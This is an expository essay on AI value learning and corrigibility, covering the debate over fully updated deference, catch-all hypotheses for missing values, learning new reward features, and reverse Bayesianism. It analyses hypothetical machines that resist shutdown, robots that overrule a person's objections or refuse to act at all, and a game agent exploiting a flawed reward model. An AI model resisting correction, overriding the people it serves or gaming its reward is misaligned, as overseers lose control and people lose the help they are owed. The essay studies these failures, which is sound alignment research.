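In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her values, which they acknowledge is an important limitation. If there were other sources, the robot might have reason to disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers this a serious obstacle, which he and his colleagues call the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains their argument and reports an exchange about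 it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed assistance games.

In the post's example, a machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it guesses between the other two, or makes some of each, it can expect only half of the best possible result. People left to themselves would presumably pursue what they really want. If the machine thinks they would achieve more than half of the best result, it should let them switch it off.

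But the machine does better if it resists the shutdown, finds out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then produces what they prefer. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. In Yudkowsky's account, it can reach this point while it still has doubts, because it stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve them. It can also foresee this, which gives it a reason to protect itself from shutdown now.

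If people wanted neither paperclips nor staples, they would have no way to correct the machine. It might pay close attention to their favourite colour and still fill the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that making a machine uncertain about its goal does not make it accept correction, even when the uncertainty is about what people want.

Convincing the machine that it can learn nothing more from people does not solve the problem. The machine was willing to be switched off only because it expected people's decisions to reflect the right values. It could learn from any decisions that did, so if it believes it can learn nothing from people, it has no reason to defer to them. Doubts that no observation could resolve do not help either, because the machine will average over them and act as though it had a single fixed goal.

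Russell replied that this is a misunderstanding of the proposal. In his view, the machine could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given it a prior that ruled out everything except paperclips and staples. With a broad prior, a machine that could still learn something would act cautiously, ask permission and observe. He added that observing is an action like any other, so the machine can announce that it intends to keep observing and let people object. He sees no problem with it continuing if the observation is certain to be harmless, and otherwise the machine has the usual reason to let people decide.

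Russell added that a small error in the prior might be tolerable. If maximising the machine's best hypothesis gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from their true values, so maximising its result would destroy everything they care about. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

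Another reply to Yudkowsky's argument starts by assuming that the machine's hypotheses include people's true values. A machine that has studied all the evidence and still resists shutdown then believes that shutdown would be bad by those values. If it is right, people are better off because it resisted. But it might be wrong, because developers may select machines for acting effectively rather than for having accurate beliefs. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is a combination of two others, a prior that leaves out the truth and the difficulty of keeping a machine's beliefs accurate while its developers compete with others.

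This reply is right about where the problem comes from, but it assumes the prior is good, so it is of little use to people who expect the prior to be wrong. They wanted machines that accept correction because they doubted that anyone could write down a learning procedure that reaches the right values, even with unlimited evidence. Someone could still hope that machines will remain far from having all the evidence for a long time, or that researchers who study human reasoning will improve the models of human error quickly enough to keep up. These hopes depend on how the technology develops, and neither shows that a fully updated machine would accept correction.

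### Whether a catch-all changes the argument

A catch-all seems to meet Russell's condition, because a machine that reserves probability for "none of the above" has not ruled out anything people care about. But the machine will keep deferring only if the catch-all remains probable and the machine has no better source of information than the person's answers.

The catch-all may not remain probable. Suppose the plans that spare the floor are also quieter, and her objections fall to 30% of evenings. After 100 such evenings, the probability of the catch-all that predicts objections on 50% of evenings has fallen from 65% to about 0.05%. The robot then has almost no reason to defer. With the same possible outcomes as before, asking would be better than acting only if she gave the wrong answer less than about one time in 3,000.

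A vaguer catch-all loses probability more slowly. If it weights every steady objection rate equally, its probability is about 4% after the same 110 evenings and still about 1% after 900 more at the same rate. Even at 4%, however, the robot should overrule anyone who errs more than about 3% of the time, and the person in the example errs far more often.

Suppose the robot then adopts a new plan that is as loud as the old ones, and she objects every evening. The robot has not learned that noise matters, so it treats her first objections as errors. Each objection multiplies the odds of the catch-all that gives an objection a 50% chance, relative to H2, by 5/3. If that catch-all started at 0.05% and she had her usual error rate, the robot would overrule her fifteen evenings in a row before it began to respect her objections.

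This is an improvement on the robot without a catch-all, which would overrule her indefinitely. Some critics of Yudkowsky's argument expect good Bayesian learners to behave like the robot with one. They argue that if people keep trying to shut down a machine that assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to their doing so, it should treat this as evidence that it is missing a hypothesis and start looking for new ones. That seems correct, provided that the machine has room for such a hypothesis and that people get enough chances to object. After fifteen noisy evenings, the family would be miserable but could still object on the sixteenth. A machine that could do permanent damage on the first occasion would not be safe in the same way.

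A large enough possible harm can also keep the robot deferring when the catch-all is improbable. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.05% and she rejects 30% of good plans, the robot should still ask if, under the catch-all, there were an even chance that the plan was worse than about −4,800 and she could be relied on to stop it. Household cleaning rarely involves such stakes, but decisions about medicines or power supplies might. For these, designers would have to choose how bad the unknown could be, and that choice would strongly affect whether the robot asks.

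Suppose instead that the catch-all stays at 65%. The robot might still prefer studying the person to obeying her. With her usual errors, letting her decide is worth 1.81 an evening, while knowing the true value of each plan would be worth 3.04. Over 100 evenings, obeying her would earn 181. If the robot spent the first ten evenings studying her without cleaning, and could then judge every plan perfectly, it would earn 274 over the remaining ninety. By its own estimate, it could study her for up to 40 evenings and still earn more than by obeying her throughout. This incentive comes from her mistakes. If she were perfectly reliable, obeying her would earn 3.04 an evening, and study would add nothing.

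The calculation assumes that studying her would work. It would in the paperclip example, because the machine can state exactly what it needs to find out. The cleaning robot can't, and ten evenings of observation might leave it no better at judging plans. Her answer may be the only information it can get about whether tonight's plan is acceptable. Here the catch-all does strengthen the case for deference, and Yudkowsky's argument has less force.

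The protection lasts only while the robot remains ignorant. A robot that recorded her answers alongside raw sound and video might learn to predict them without forming a concept of noise. It would then have as little need to ask her as a robot that understood her. If it did acquire a feature for noise, it could learn how much she minds each kind and begin to overrule her again.

Karni and Vierø allow what they call the sense of ignorance to shrink, stay the same or grow after such a discovery. Mapping unknown parts of the Earth left less to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised new questions. A robot that learns about noise could reasonably conclude that one gap has closed, or that its original list was so poor that other values are probably missing too. Their theory can represent either reaction but does not determine whether the catch-all should shrink. They note that a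 decision maker whose sense of ignorance never shrinks is committed to the view that there will always be more to discover.

A catch-all therefore only partly solves the problem of fully updated deference. It removes one condition that makes the problem severe, a prior that gives the truth zero probability, and it lets repeated objections restore deference after the learner has lost it. But a learner will still stop deferring if it comes to trust its stated hypotheses or finds a more reliable source than the person's answers.

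### A robot that never cleans

A robot can end up doing nothing if its designers, worried about overconfidence, make the catch-all very probable or set v very low. Before the first evening, when the probabilities of H1, H2 and the catch-all are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected worth of cleaning is 7.2 + 0.1v. If v were below −72, the robot would not clean without permission, even though nobody had ever objected.

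Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this drawback by imagining a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying preferences. The robot receives a noisy signal of what each customer wants, and the designer can make it more or less uncertain than the signal warrants. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. Greater uncertainty makes it more willing to let people switch it off, but any uncertainty beyond the posterior's makes it less useful. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, since an uncertain robot is then less likely to propose a good one. They conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

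Inaction also prevents the robot from learning that its caution was unnecessary. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never skipped the ritual, so every sunrise is consistent with its belief. Similarly, a robot that never cleans has no plans for people to object to, so nothing it observes can lower the probability of the catch-all.

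A robot that always asks before cleaning avoids this problem, but it takes up the person's time. Given her usual errors, asking improves the expected result by about 0.4 an evening. If the effort of answering outweighs that gain, the robot should stop asking and run the plan, even though it assigns a 32% chance to the plan being worth −5. It could do better by asking about several evenings at once, or by returning to plans she has already accepted.

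## Where new value hypotheses come from

If the catch-all hypothesis is probable, the cleaning robot has a reason to look for a missing value, but no hint of what that value might be. It still needs a source for the idea of noise, in a form it can compute from its sensors and use to choose a plan.

### Showing the robot what it lacks

People usually teach a robot by demonstrating the whole task. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had them demonstrate only the missing feature. In their example, a robot arm carries a mug over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If the push makes her rationality look low, the robot asks for help. The person then places the arm above the laptop and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace, which starts where the feature is strongest and ends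 where it is absent.

The robot learns from the traces in four steps:

1. It collects several traces, ideally in different directions and from different heights.
2. It turns them into comparisons. Within a trace, every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. The starting states of all the traces should have equal values, and so should the final states. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in one of the experiments, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties.
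3. It trains a small neural network φ, which turns the robot's raw measurements into a number between 0 and 1, to agree with these comparisons. People's hands wobble, so the robot treats each comparison as a noisily rational choice between two states, with φ in place of the reward.
4. It adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero, goes back to the original push, and uses that push to adjust the weight.

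In the first experiments, an expert taught six features to a seven-joint robot arm. The researchers tested each learned feature on 10,000 states, many of them far from the traces. The errors were significantly smaller than an untrained network's (p < 0.0001), and they shrank as the expert supplied more traces. The hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, was learned only roughly.

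The researchers also compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward from whole demonstrations. In three tasks with one feature missing, the robot that learned from traces came closer to the true reward with any amount of data (p < 0.0001), even though the average demonstration contained 61 states and the average trace only 39.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real arm. Their features were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could miss a real difference. Rewards built on these features, with weights set by expert corrections, were more accurate than those deep inverse reinforcement learning produced from expert demonstrations. *Inducing Structure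 in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating how they combine.

The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study does not show whether someone who has just pushed a robot away can work out what to show it. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to struggle with abstract features such as comfort. The network can also build a feature only from what the robot measures, which in this study was the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand. When the researchers trained the network on positions and orientations together, it picked up accidental correlations, so they gave it only one or the other. To choose, they had to know roughly what the missing feature was.

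The cleaning robot could have the same problem. Suppose the person runs it at full power beside the child's door, then lowers the power as she leads it down the hallway. Distance from the door would explain these traces as well as loudness would. A robot that learned distance would avoid the hallway but still run at full power in the room below. She could tell the two apart by varying the power while keeping the robot in one place, but she would first have to realise that the robot might confuse them.

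### Putting the reason into words

If the person can say the plan is too loud, she may not need to give any traces. A language model can turn her words into a feature, and can also propose features when she has said nothing.

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a person's demonstration of a movement and the movement the robot currently rated best. They asked the model to name a single feature that explained the difference and write code to compute it. Inverse reinforcement learning then set the features' weights, and the cycle repeated until the robot's movement was close enough to the demonstration.

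They scored the resulting movements from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When they moved a laptop that the arm was supposed to avoid, their method scored 0.93, while a language model that proposed features and weights without seeing a demonstration scored 0.61. When they moved a person the arm was supposed to keep its cup away from, both methods scored 0.53.

The language model had a lot of help. For the arm, Peng and colleagues described a scene with a person, a laptop and a tabletop, and asked the model for a feature that code could compute from the robot's position relative to objects. These instructions would have ruled out noise from the start. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot's movement was close enough, which nobody could do in a real home. They acknowledge that their method works only when the language model's expectations match what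 the person wants.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a person's typed corrections to revise a robot's list of features. If she tells the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop, a language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl that no longer seems relevant. In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX had average scores between 0.91 and 1.00, compared with scores between 0.64 and 0.99 when the same language model rewrote the whole list at once.

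Twelve people also used FLEX to correct a simulated arm. They rated it significantly better at understanding their intent (p = 0.006) than Peng and colleagues' method, which can only add features. The researchers had again chosen preferences in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and they showed participants the ideal movement. The researchers report that FLEX easily handles widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Both studies used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

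FLEX's other edits could cause problems for the cleaning robot. After a complaint about noise, the language model might broaden the noise feature until the robot avoided all noise at all hours, or remove the floor wear feature because the complaint did not mention floors. FLEX also learns from corrections which features matter but not how much, so "slightly too loud" and "unbearably loud" would have the same effect.

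A language model can also list possible reasons before anyone has objected. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) gave a model pairs of options, such as two films or two responses to a moral dilemma, and asked why someone might choose either. They had the model condense its answers into ten dimensions, including emotional depth for films and privacy for dilemmas. Their system then learned from 20 choices how much each person cared about each dimension. Some participants also saw the system's inferences in plain language and could correct them.

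The study on dilemmas had 450 participants and the one on films had 449. Using the ten dimensions instead of ten random ones made predictions of people's choices 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people confirm or delete the system's inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films it made no significant difference (a drop of 0.7 points, p = 0.84), yet participants clearly preferred the summaries that took their feedback into account. A person may therefore approve of a description of her values that does not predict her choices any better. If the cleaning robot suggests that she dislikes noise and she agrees, it should still check this against her record.

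The system also ignores any difference between options that falls outside its ten dimensions. If music were not one of them, someone who chooses films for their music would have the same problem as the person whose robot has no feature for noise.

### Testing the proposals

Some of a language model's proposals will be wrong, so several researchers use Bayes' rule to weigh them. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many formal models of it. The method then averages the conclusions drawn from each model, giving more weight to models that explain the data better.

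*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a small set of hypotheses, each a sentence paired with a short program. After a new observation, a language model revises some of them, and the system then reweights the whole set, favouring short sentences and programs whose output matches the evidence. In one test, people had to work out 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Limited to five proposals, the system predicted which rules people would find hard better than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000 candidates.

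The system was meant to imitate human learners, and it also reproduces one of their weaknesses. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they stick with it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, when "multiples of three" would fit every number except 31. The system did the same, especially when it tracked fewer hypotheses. A value learner that considers only a few proposals could similarly get stuck on an early one.

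Suppose a language model reads the cleaning robot's record, in which most of the person's objections were to plans that included the hallway. It might propose that she dislikes noise near the child's room, that she is worried about the hallway rug, or that she wants the hallway clear at bedtime. All three predict objections to hallway plans, so the record can't distinguish them. A quiet pass along the hallway might distinguish the first from the other two, because she should accept it if noise is the problem and object otherwise.

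Piriyakulkij and colleagues choose such experiments by expected information gain, which is how much the result is likely to change the system's beliefs. They applied the same rule to a simulated shopping assistant, which asked more informative questions than a language model without the rule. However, the assistant was choosing from a fixed list of products. The cleaning robot could ask whether the problem is the noise, the rug or the blocked hallway, which would be quicker than an experiment and less likely to wake the child. But if the real reason is not on its list, an open question such as "What is wrong with the plan?" would be more useful.

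Ma and colleagues used 30 multiple-choice questions to test how well language models choose among hypotheses and how well they generate them. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, a language model that compared the candidates in pairs picked it every time. When the model had to generate ten candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, and none of the other methods exceeded 37%. The results suggest that generating the right hypothesis is much harder than recognising it, though these questions are a poor guide to what people want from a household robot.

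### Revising a reward that no longer fits

A learner may be able to detect and correct a bad reward function without new human input. An experiment with a simple video game called Humans shows how. Small figures fleeing danger enter from the left, and the player saves them by drilling through obstacles so they can leave on the right. The player can also blow up a figure, which clears nearby obstacles but kills that figure and any others close by. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows after every rescue, and a large yellow frowning face appears after every explosion.

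The experimenter trained a reward model on the frames just before and after each rescue in games a person had played. The model mostly learned to detect growth in the yellow bar. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow, so the model scored the face even higher than a rescue. An agent that played to maximise these scores blew up one figure after another.

The experimenter then had the agent correct its reward in three stages:

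1. **Comparison.** The agent collected the moments that scored highest in its own games and compared them with the rescues in the person's games. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost immediately, whereas it took longer to separate the game's first ten levels from the next ten.
2. **Retraining.** The agent labelled its own high-scoring moments as unrewarding and trained a second reward model. The best policy under this model was to drill constantly, which is almost as good as careful play.
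3. **Caution.** The agent did not know for certain which reward model was right, so it looked for a policy that did well under whichever model scored it lower. This policy also saved nearly all the figures. Averaging the two models after putting them on the same scale gave unstable results, and giving extra weight to the first model was disastrous.

A difference at the first stage does not prove that the reward is wrong, because the agent may have found a better way to do what the person wants. The agent could show her examples from both sets and ask whether both are good. The cleaning robot could do the same if its highest-rated plans looked very different from the plans she had accepted.

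Another programmer reran the experiment and found that the second reward model still had not learned what a rescue was. Even with 720 unrewarding examples, its response to a growing bar without a rescue hardly changed (from 0.58 to 0.60), and its response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near zero. The programmer argued that because the bar moves after every rescue in ordinary play, examples from play can teach the model to reject explosions but cannot teach it that the rescue is what matters. Adding as few as 40 edited frames that showed a rescue with a frozen bar, labelled as rewarding, raised the response to such rescues and lowered the response to the bar alone from 0.52 to 0.19.

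The person's objections are like the unrewarding examples. The robot can learn from them to stop proposing hallway plans without learning that noise is the reason. It would learn more from a quiet hallway plan that she accepted, but it has no reason to propose one, because it chooses plans for their speed and effect on the floor. The programmer could edit the frames only because he already knew that rescues were what counted.

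### New awareness or a longer search

If a language model suggests that the person minds noise near a sleeping child, the robot may have become aware of something new, or it may have found a hypothesis that was available all along. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) favours the second description, because it treats asking a language model for hypotheses as sampling from a distribution that the model already implies over a hypothesis space. On Steele and Stefánsson's practical definition, however, the robot was unaware of noise until the language model mentioned it, because it could not have taken noise into account that evening. Both descriptions can be right, since the robot's awareness can grow while the space that the language model samples from stays the same.

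A language model can in principle produce almost any sentence, but the robot will see only a small fraction of the hypotheses the model could generate. If each proposal has a 1% chance of naming the right value, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent proposals will name it, and this rises to 99% if each has only a one in 10,000 chance. The robot therefore still needs a catch-all for the hypotheses it has not sampled and for any values that are hard to put into words.

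More sampling will not help much if the language model almost never proposes the value. The problem is worse if the same model also evaluates the proposals. In Ma and colleagues' system, language models propose goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. A model that rarely proposes a value might also rate it as implausible when the person hints at it, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake.

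Consulting a second language model is an obvious precaution, but it helps less when both models overlook the same things. Suppose each model misses something a person cares about in 10% of homes. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of homes, but if half of each model's oversights are shared, both will miss it in 5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

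Studies of creative tasks suggest the same. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared ideas from people and language models in college admissions essays, unusual uses for objects, and solutions to problems between people. Some human ideas fell in areas the models rarely covered, and these scored as well as or better than other ideas on creativity, quality and effectiveness. The gaps persisted across 66 models, and having people work with AI did not close them. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas stay within a shared range.

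Studies disagree about how similar language models are. An influential earlier study asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that their answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the analysis with 15 models and found more than two clusters for each of 12 topics. It also argues that the earlier study's baseline of unrelated texts makes any two answers to the same question look alike. None of this research asked language models to guess what a particular person values, so the size of their blind spots on that task is unknown.

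A shared blind spot is hardest to notice when a wrong proposal fits the evidence. Suppose the person's real concern is noise, but the language models suggest only that she wants the hallway left alone. That explains her record about as well as noise does, so the catch-all would lose probability and the robot would stop looking for other explanations. It would avoid the hallway, and she would have little reason to object until it ran at full power somewhere else within earshot of the child. Feature traces do not depend on what a language model proposes. She could use them to teach the robot to avoid a particular whine from its motor, even if neither she nor the model had a word for it, as long as the robot's microphone could pick it up.

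## How probability shifts when a new value is conceived

Suppose a language model suggests to the cleaning robot that the person may mind noise near her sleeping child, and the robot acquires a feature for loudness. It can now state a third hypothesis, H3, that she minds noise. Before the suggestion, after six objections in ten evenings, the robot gave 0.3% to H1 (she cares only about speed), 35% to H2 (she cares about speed and wear on the floor) and 65% to the catch-all. It now has to assign H3 a probability and decide whether to change the older ones. Bayes' rule doesn't determine either, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses that already have some.

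### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known answer, which is that awareness growth should leave the relative probabilities of previously conceived events unchanged. If P is the agent's probability function before the discovery and P⁺ is the one after it, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

A and B are any two events that the agent could already describe, that both had positive probability, and that cannot both happen. Steele and Stefánsson include the last condition because the rule fails in simple cases without it. Suppose the woman in their rent-or-buy example gives noisy neighbours a probability of 2/3 and a rent increase a probability of 1/2, then gives 1/5 to the new possibility that the landlord will sell. The probability of a rent increase falls to 2/5, but she has no reason to change her mind about the neighbours, so the ratio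 of the two probabilities goes from 4:3 to 5:3. Noisy and quiet neighbours do exclude each other, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 2:1.

The table shows the rule applied to two robots. The first has a catch-all, and four fifths of the catch-all's probability moves to H3. The second has no catch-all and gives H3 about the same probability as the first does.

| | With a catch-all, before | With a catch-all, after | Without a catch-all, before | Without a catch-all, after |
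|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: speed only | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| H2: speed and floor wear | 35% | 35% | 99.3% | 47.6% |
| H3: noise | – | 52% | – | 52% |
| Catch-all | 65% | 13% | – | – |

For both robots, H2 remains about 133 times as probable as H1. The robot with a catch-all can take H3's probability from the catch-all and leave H1 and H2 unchanged. The robot without one has to take it from H1 and H2, and the rule requires it to reduce both by the same proportion.

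The catch-all needs careful labelling because its wording determines whether its probability changes when the robot conceives of noise. "Neither H1 nor H2" keeps its 65%, so its ratio to H2 does not change. "None of the hypotheses stated so far" falls to 13%, because the list now includes noise. The rule applies to the first description, which covers the same possibilities before and after.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) explain in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule is called "reverse" because the old probabilities are a Bayesian update of the new ones. If the robot without a catch-all later learned that H3 was false, ordinary updating would return its probabilities to 99.3% and 0.7%.

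### The axioms behind the rule

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how a person would bet, most of which are standard axioms of expected utility theory. The person can compare any two bets, and her rankings are transitive. A small enough change in the odds does not reverse a strict preference. Mixing two bets with the same third bet does not change which of them she prefers. She prefers a bet that pays a better prize in some situation she considers possible, and she is not indifferent among all bets.

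Two further axioms connect her choices before and after a discovery. Under "invariant risk preferences", her ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on which acts she is considering. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) reports that other economists have since shown this axiom to be redundant. Under "awareness consistency", her preferences among bets on the old possibilities stay the same when her awareness grows, as long as the bets pay equally if one of the new possibilities is true.

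The awareness consistency axiom keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the existing hypotheses fixed when a new one is added. Suppose the robot's designers can choose between a bet that pays 133 units if H1 is true and a bet that pays 1 unit if H2 is true. If H2 is 133 times as probable as H1, the bets are equally good. The designers then add H3 to the list, and neither bet pays anything if H3 is true. Under the axiom, they must remain indifferent between the bets, which makes sense only if H2 is still 133 times as probable as H1.

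*Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) derives the same rule without assuming expected utility. It assumes only that the person has definite probabilities and prefers better chances of better prizes.

These derivations show what someone who accepts the rule is committed to, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who doubts it, because anyone who thinks conceiving of noise should change the odds between H1 and H2 will also think it should change which bet to take.

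### Expansion and refinement

Karni and Vierø's framework precisely distinguishes an expansion from a refinement. In this framework, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. Suppose the robot has a fast plan and a gentle plan, and knows of two possible consequences, a contented person and a scuffed floor. There are four states, because each plan could have either consequence.

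If the robot discovers a third consequence, that the child wakes, the result is an expansion from four states to nine. The original four remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one plan wakes the child. If the robot instead discovers a third plan, the result is a refinement from four states to eight. Each original state splits in two, depending on which of the two consequences the new plan would have.

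Under the rule, when an expansion adds new states, the probability of every old state falls by the same proportion, and the new states receive the difference. When a refinement splits each old state in two, the probabilities of the two parts add up to that of the original state.

### How much the new hypothesis gets

The rule does not require H3 to take four fifths of the catch-all's probability. If H3 took one fifth, it would have 13%, the catch-all would keep 52%, and H2 would still be 133 times as probable as H1. Chakravarty and colleagues quote Karni and Vierø acknowledging that their theory does not predict the probability of new events.

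The size of this share can decide what the robot does. Suppose tonight's plan is still worth 10 under H1 and 4 under H2, but is worth −5 under H3 and zero on average if all three are false. If H3 takes four fifths of the catch-all's probability, the plan's expected worth is about −1.2 and the robot should leave the floor alone. If H3 takes one fifth, the expected worth is about 0.8 and the robot should clean. The plan breaks even when H3 takes about 44%.

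Chakravarty and colleagues fill part of this gap by assuming act independence, which means that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcomes of the others, as with separate slot machines. Suppose the robot learns that the fast plan has a 20% chance of waking the child and the gentle plan a 10% chance. Under act independence, the chance that neither plan would wake the child is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so each of the four original states keeps 72% of its probability. The chance that both would is 2%. The remaining 26% goes to states in which only one plan would wake the child, and the robot divides it according to what it already believed about the plan that would not.

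Act independence is a reasonable assumption for some pairs of acts but not for others. In Chakravarty and colleagues' examples, whether fracking for natural gas contaminates groundwater is probably independent of whether importing liquefied gas causes an explosion, but the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common HIV is. The robot's plans resemble the HIV example because both depend on how lightly the child sleeps. If the gentle plan woke the child only on nights when the fast plan would too, the chance that neither would wake the child would be 80% instead of 72%. Without act independence, the robot therefore also needs to know how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

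Even with act independence, the robot must know how probable each newly discovered outcome is. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the decision maker learns these probabilities as part of the discovery. A doctor might report a new side effect together with its frequency, but a robot told only that someone might mind noise does not learn how likely she is to mind it.

Economists have also asked whether people actually follow the rule. According to Chakravarty and colleagues, a 2021 working paper by Becker and colleagues reports experimental evidence consistent with it. Such evidence cannot settle whether a value learner should revise its beliefs the same way. Chakravarty and colleagues also cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi (2018), who showed that when someone discovers a new consequence, the model does not uniquely predict her choices among the acts open to her.

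### Discoveries that bear on old possibilities

The rule's critics point out that a new idea can change the relative probability of two old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something he had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This makes an affair less probable relative to the possibility that the two are just warm friends.

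In their example from science, nineteenth-century physicists could already compare the claim that light's measured speed is the same however fast the investigator is moving with the claim that it varies. The physicists had never considered Einstein's special theory of relativity. After he brought it to their attention and they accepted it, they became more confident in the first claim relative to the second.

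Both of these are expansions, but refinements can cause the same problem. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who knows that the local cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. She realises that the language could be simple or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose simple language. Because she associates simple language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. If she now thinks the language is 80% likely to be simple, and that 70% of films in simple language and 30% of films in difficult language are thrillers, her probability of a thriller would rise from, say, 50% to 62%.

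Steele and Stefánsson quote a case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani that requires no such background knowledge. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and an onlooker thinks the tails side always shows a lion, so he gives heads, tails and a lion 50% each. He then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay at 50%, and a lion should fall below that. The rule does not allow this, because it requires heads to remain as probable as tails and as probable as a lion. Tails and a lion must then be equally probable, which leaves Stonehenge with no probability.

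A robot with only H1 and H2 could make a similar mistake. It treats "she cares about something besides speed" and "she cares about the floor" as equivalent. If it kept the ratio of each claim's probability to H1's when it conceived of noise, noise would get a probability of zero. A catch-all prevents this because the robot never treats the two claims as equivalent.

A discovery can also change what an observer should think of someone's judgement. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) describe an observer who is fairly sure he understands a situation, sees someone take questionable actions, and concludes that she is probably irrational. When he becomes aware of a fact he had missed, he should think it more likely that she had good reasons, because he now knows he did not fully understand the situation.

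Halpern and Piermont use "shadow propositions" to represent what an agent suspects it has missed. These are placeholders in some of the possible worlds the agent considers. When the agent discovers a new idea, that idea can replace a placeholder, and the agent rules out any worlds without a placeholder.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its list of features is complete and a 40% chance that one is missing. If the list is complete, it thinks there is a 90% chance that the person is answering carelessly. If a feature is missing, it puts that chance at 20%. Its overall probability of carelessness is therefore 62%. When it acquires a feature for noise, it learns that its list was incomplete, and the probability of carelessness falls to 20%. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the odds at 62 to 38, because the robot had already conceived of both possibilities. The robot would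 then have continued to discount the person's objections, even though it had just discovered a feature that might explain them.

This inference holds only if the missing feature could explain her behaviour. If the robot learns that it had no feature for the colour of its own lights, for example, its opinion of her judgement should hardly change. If the robot had been certain that its list was complete, Halpern and Piermont's model would not constrain its new beliefs.

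Defenders of the rule could reply that the cinema-goer's original belief was flawed, since she already had evidence for a thriller and had failed to use it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she found the flaw by becoming more aware, and they see little reason to preserve a belief just found to be flawed.

Another possible reply divides the change into two steps. The person's awareness grows first, without changing the ratios, and she then learns something in the ordinary way, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens to prompt the second step. For example, the man whose friend mentions a surprise party receives no further evidence about his partner.

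That objection is weaker when the learner is a machine. Programmers have to specify each operation anyway, and they can make the robot reconsider its old evidence whenever it adds a hypothesis. But if they program it only to add the hypothesis, it will have a hypothesis about noise and still keep the odds it formed without one.

### Minding both noise and floor wear

Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in the limited settings its proponents have in mind. Wenmackers and Romeijn, for example, endorse it for mutually inconsistent scientific theories. But values are often compatible. Someone who minds noise may also mind wear on the floor, so H3 does not answer the robot's earlier question of whether she cares about the floor.

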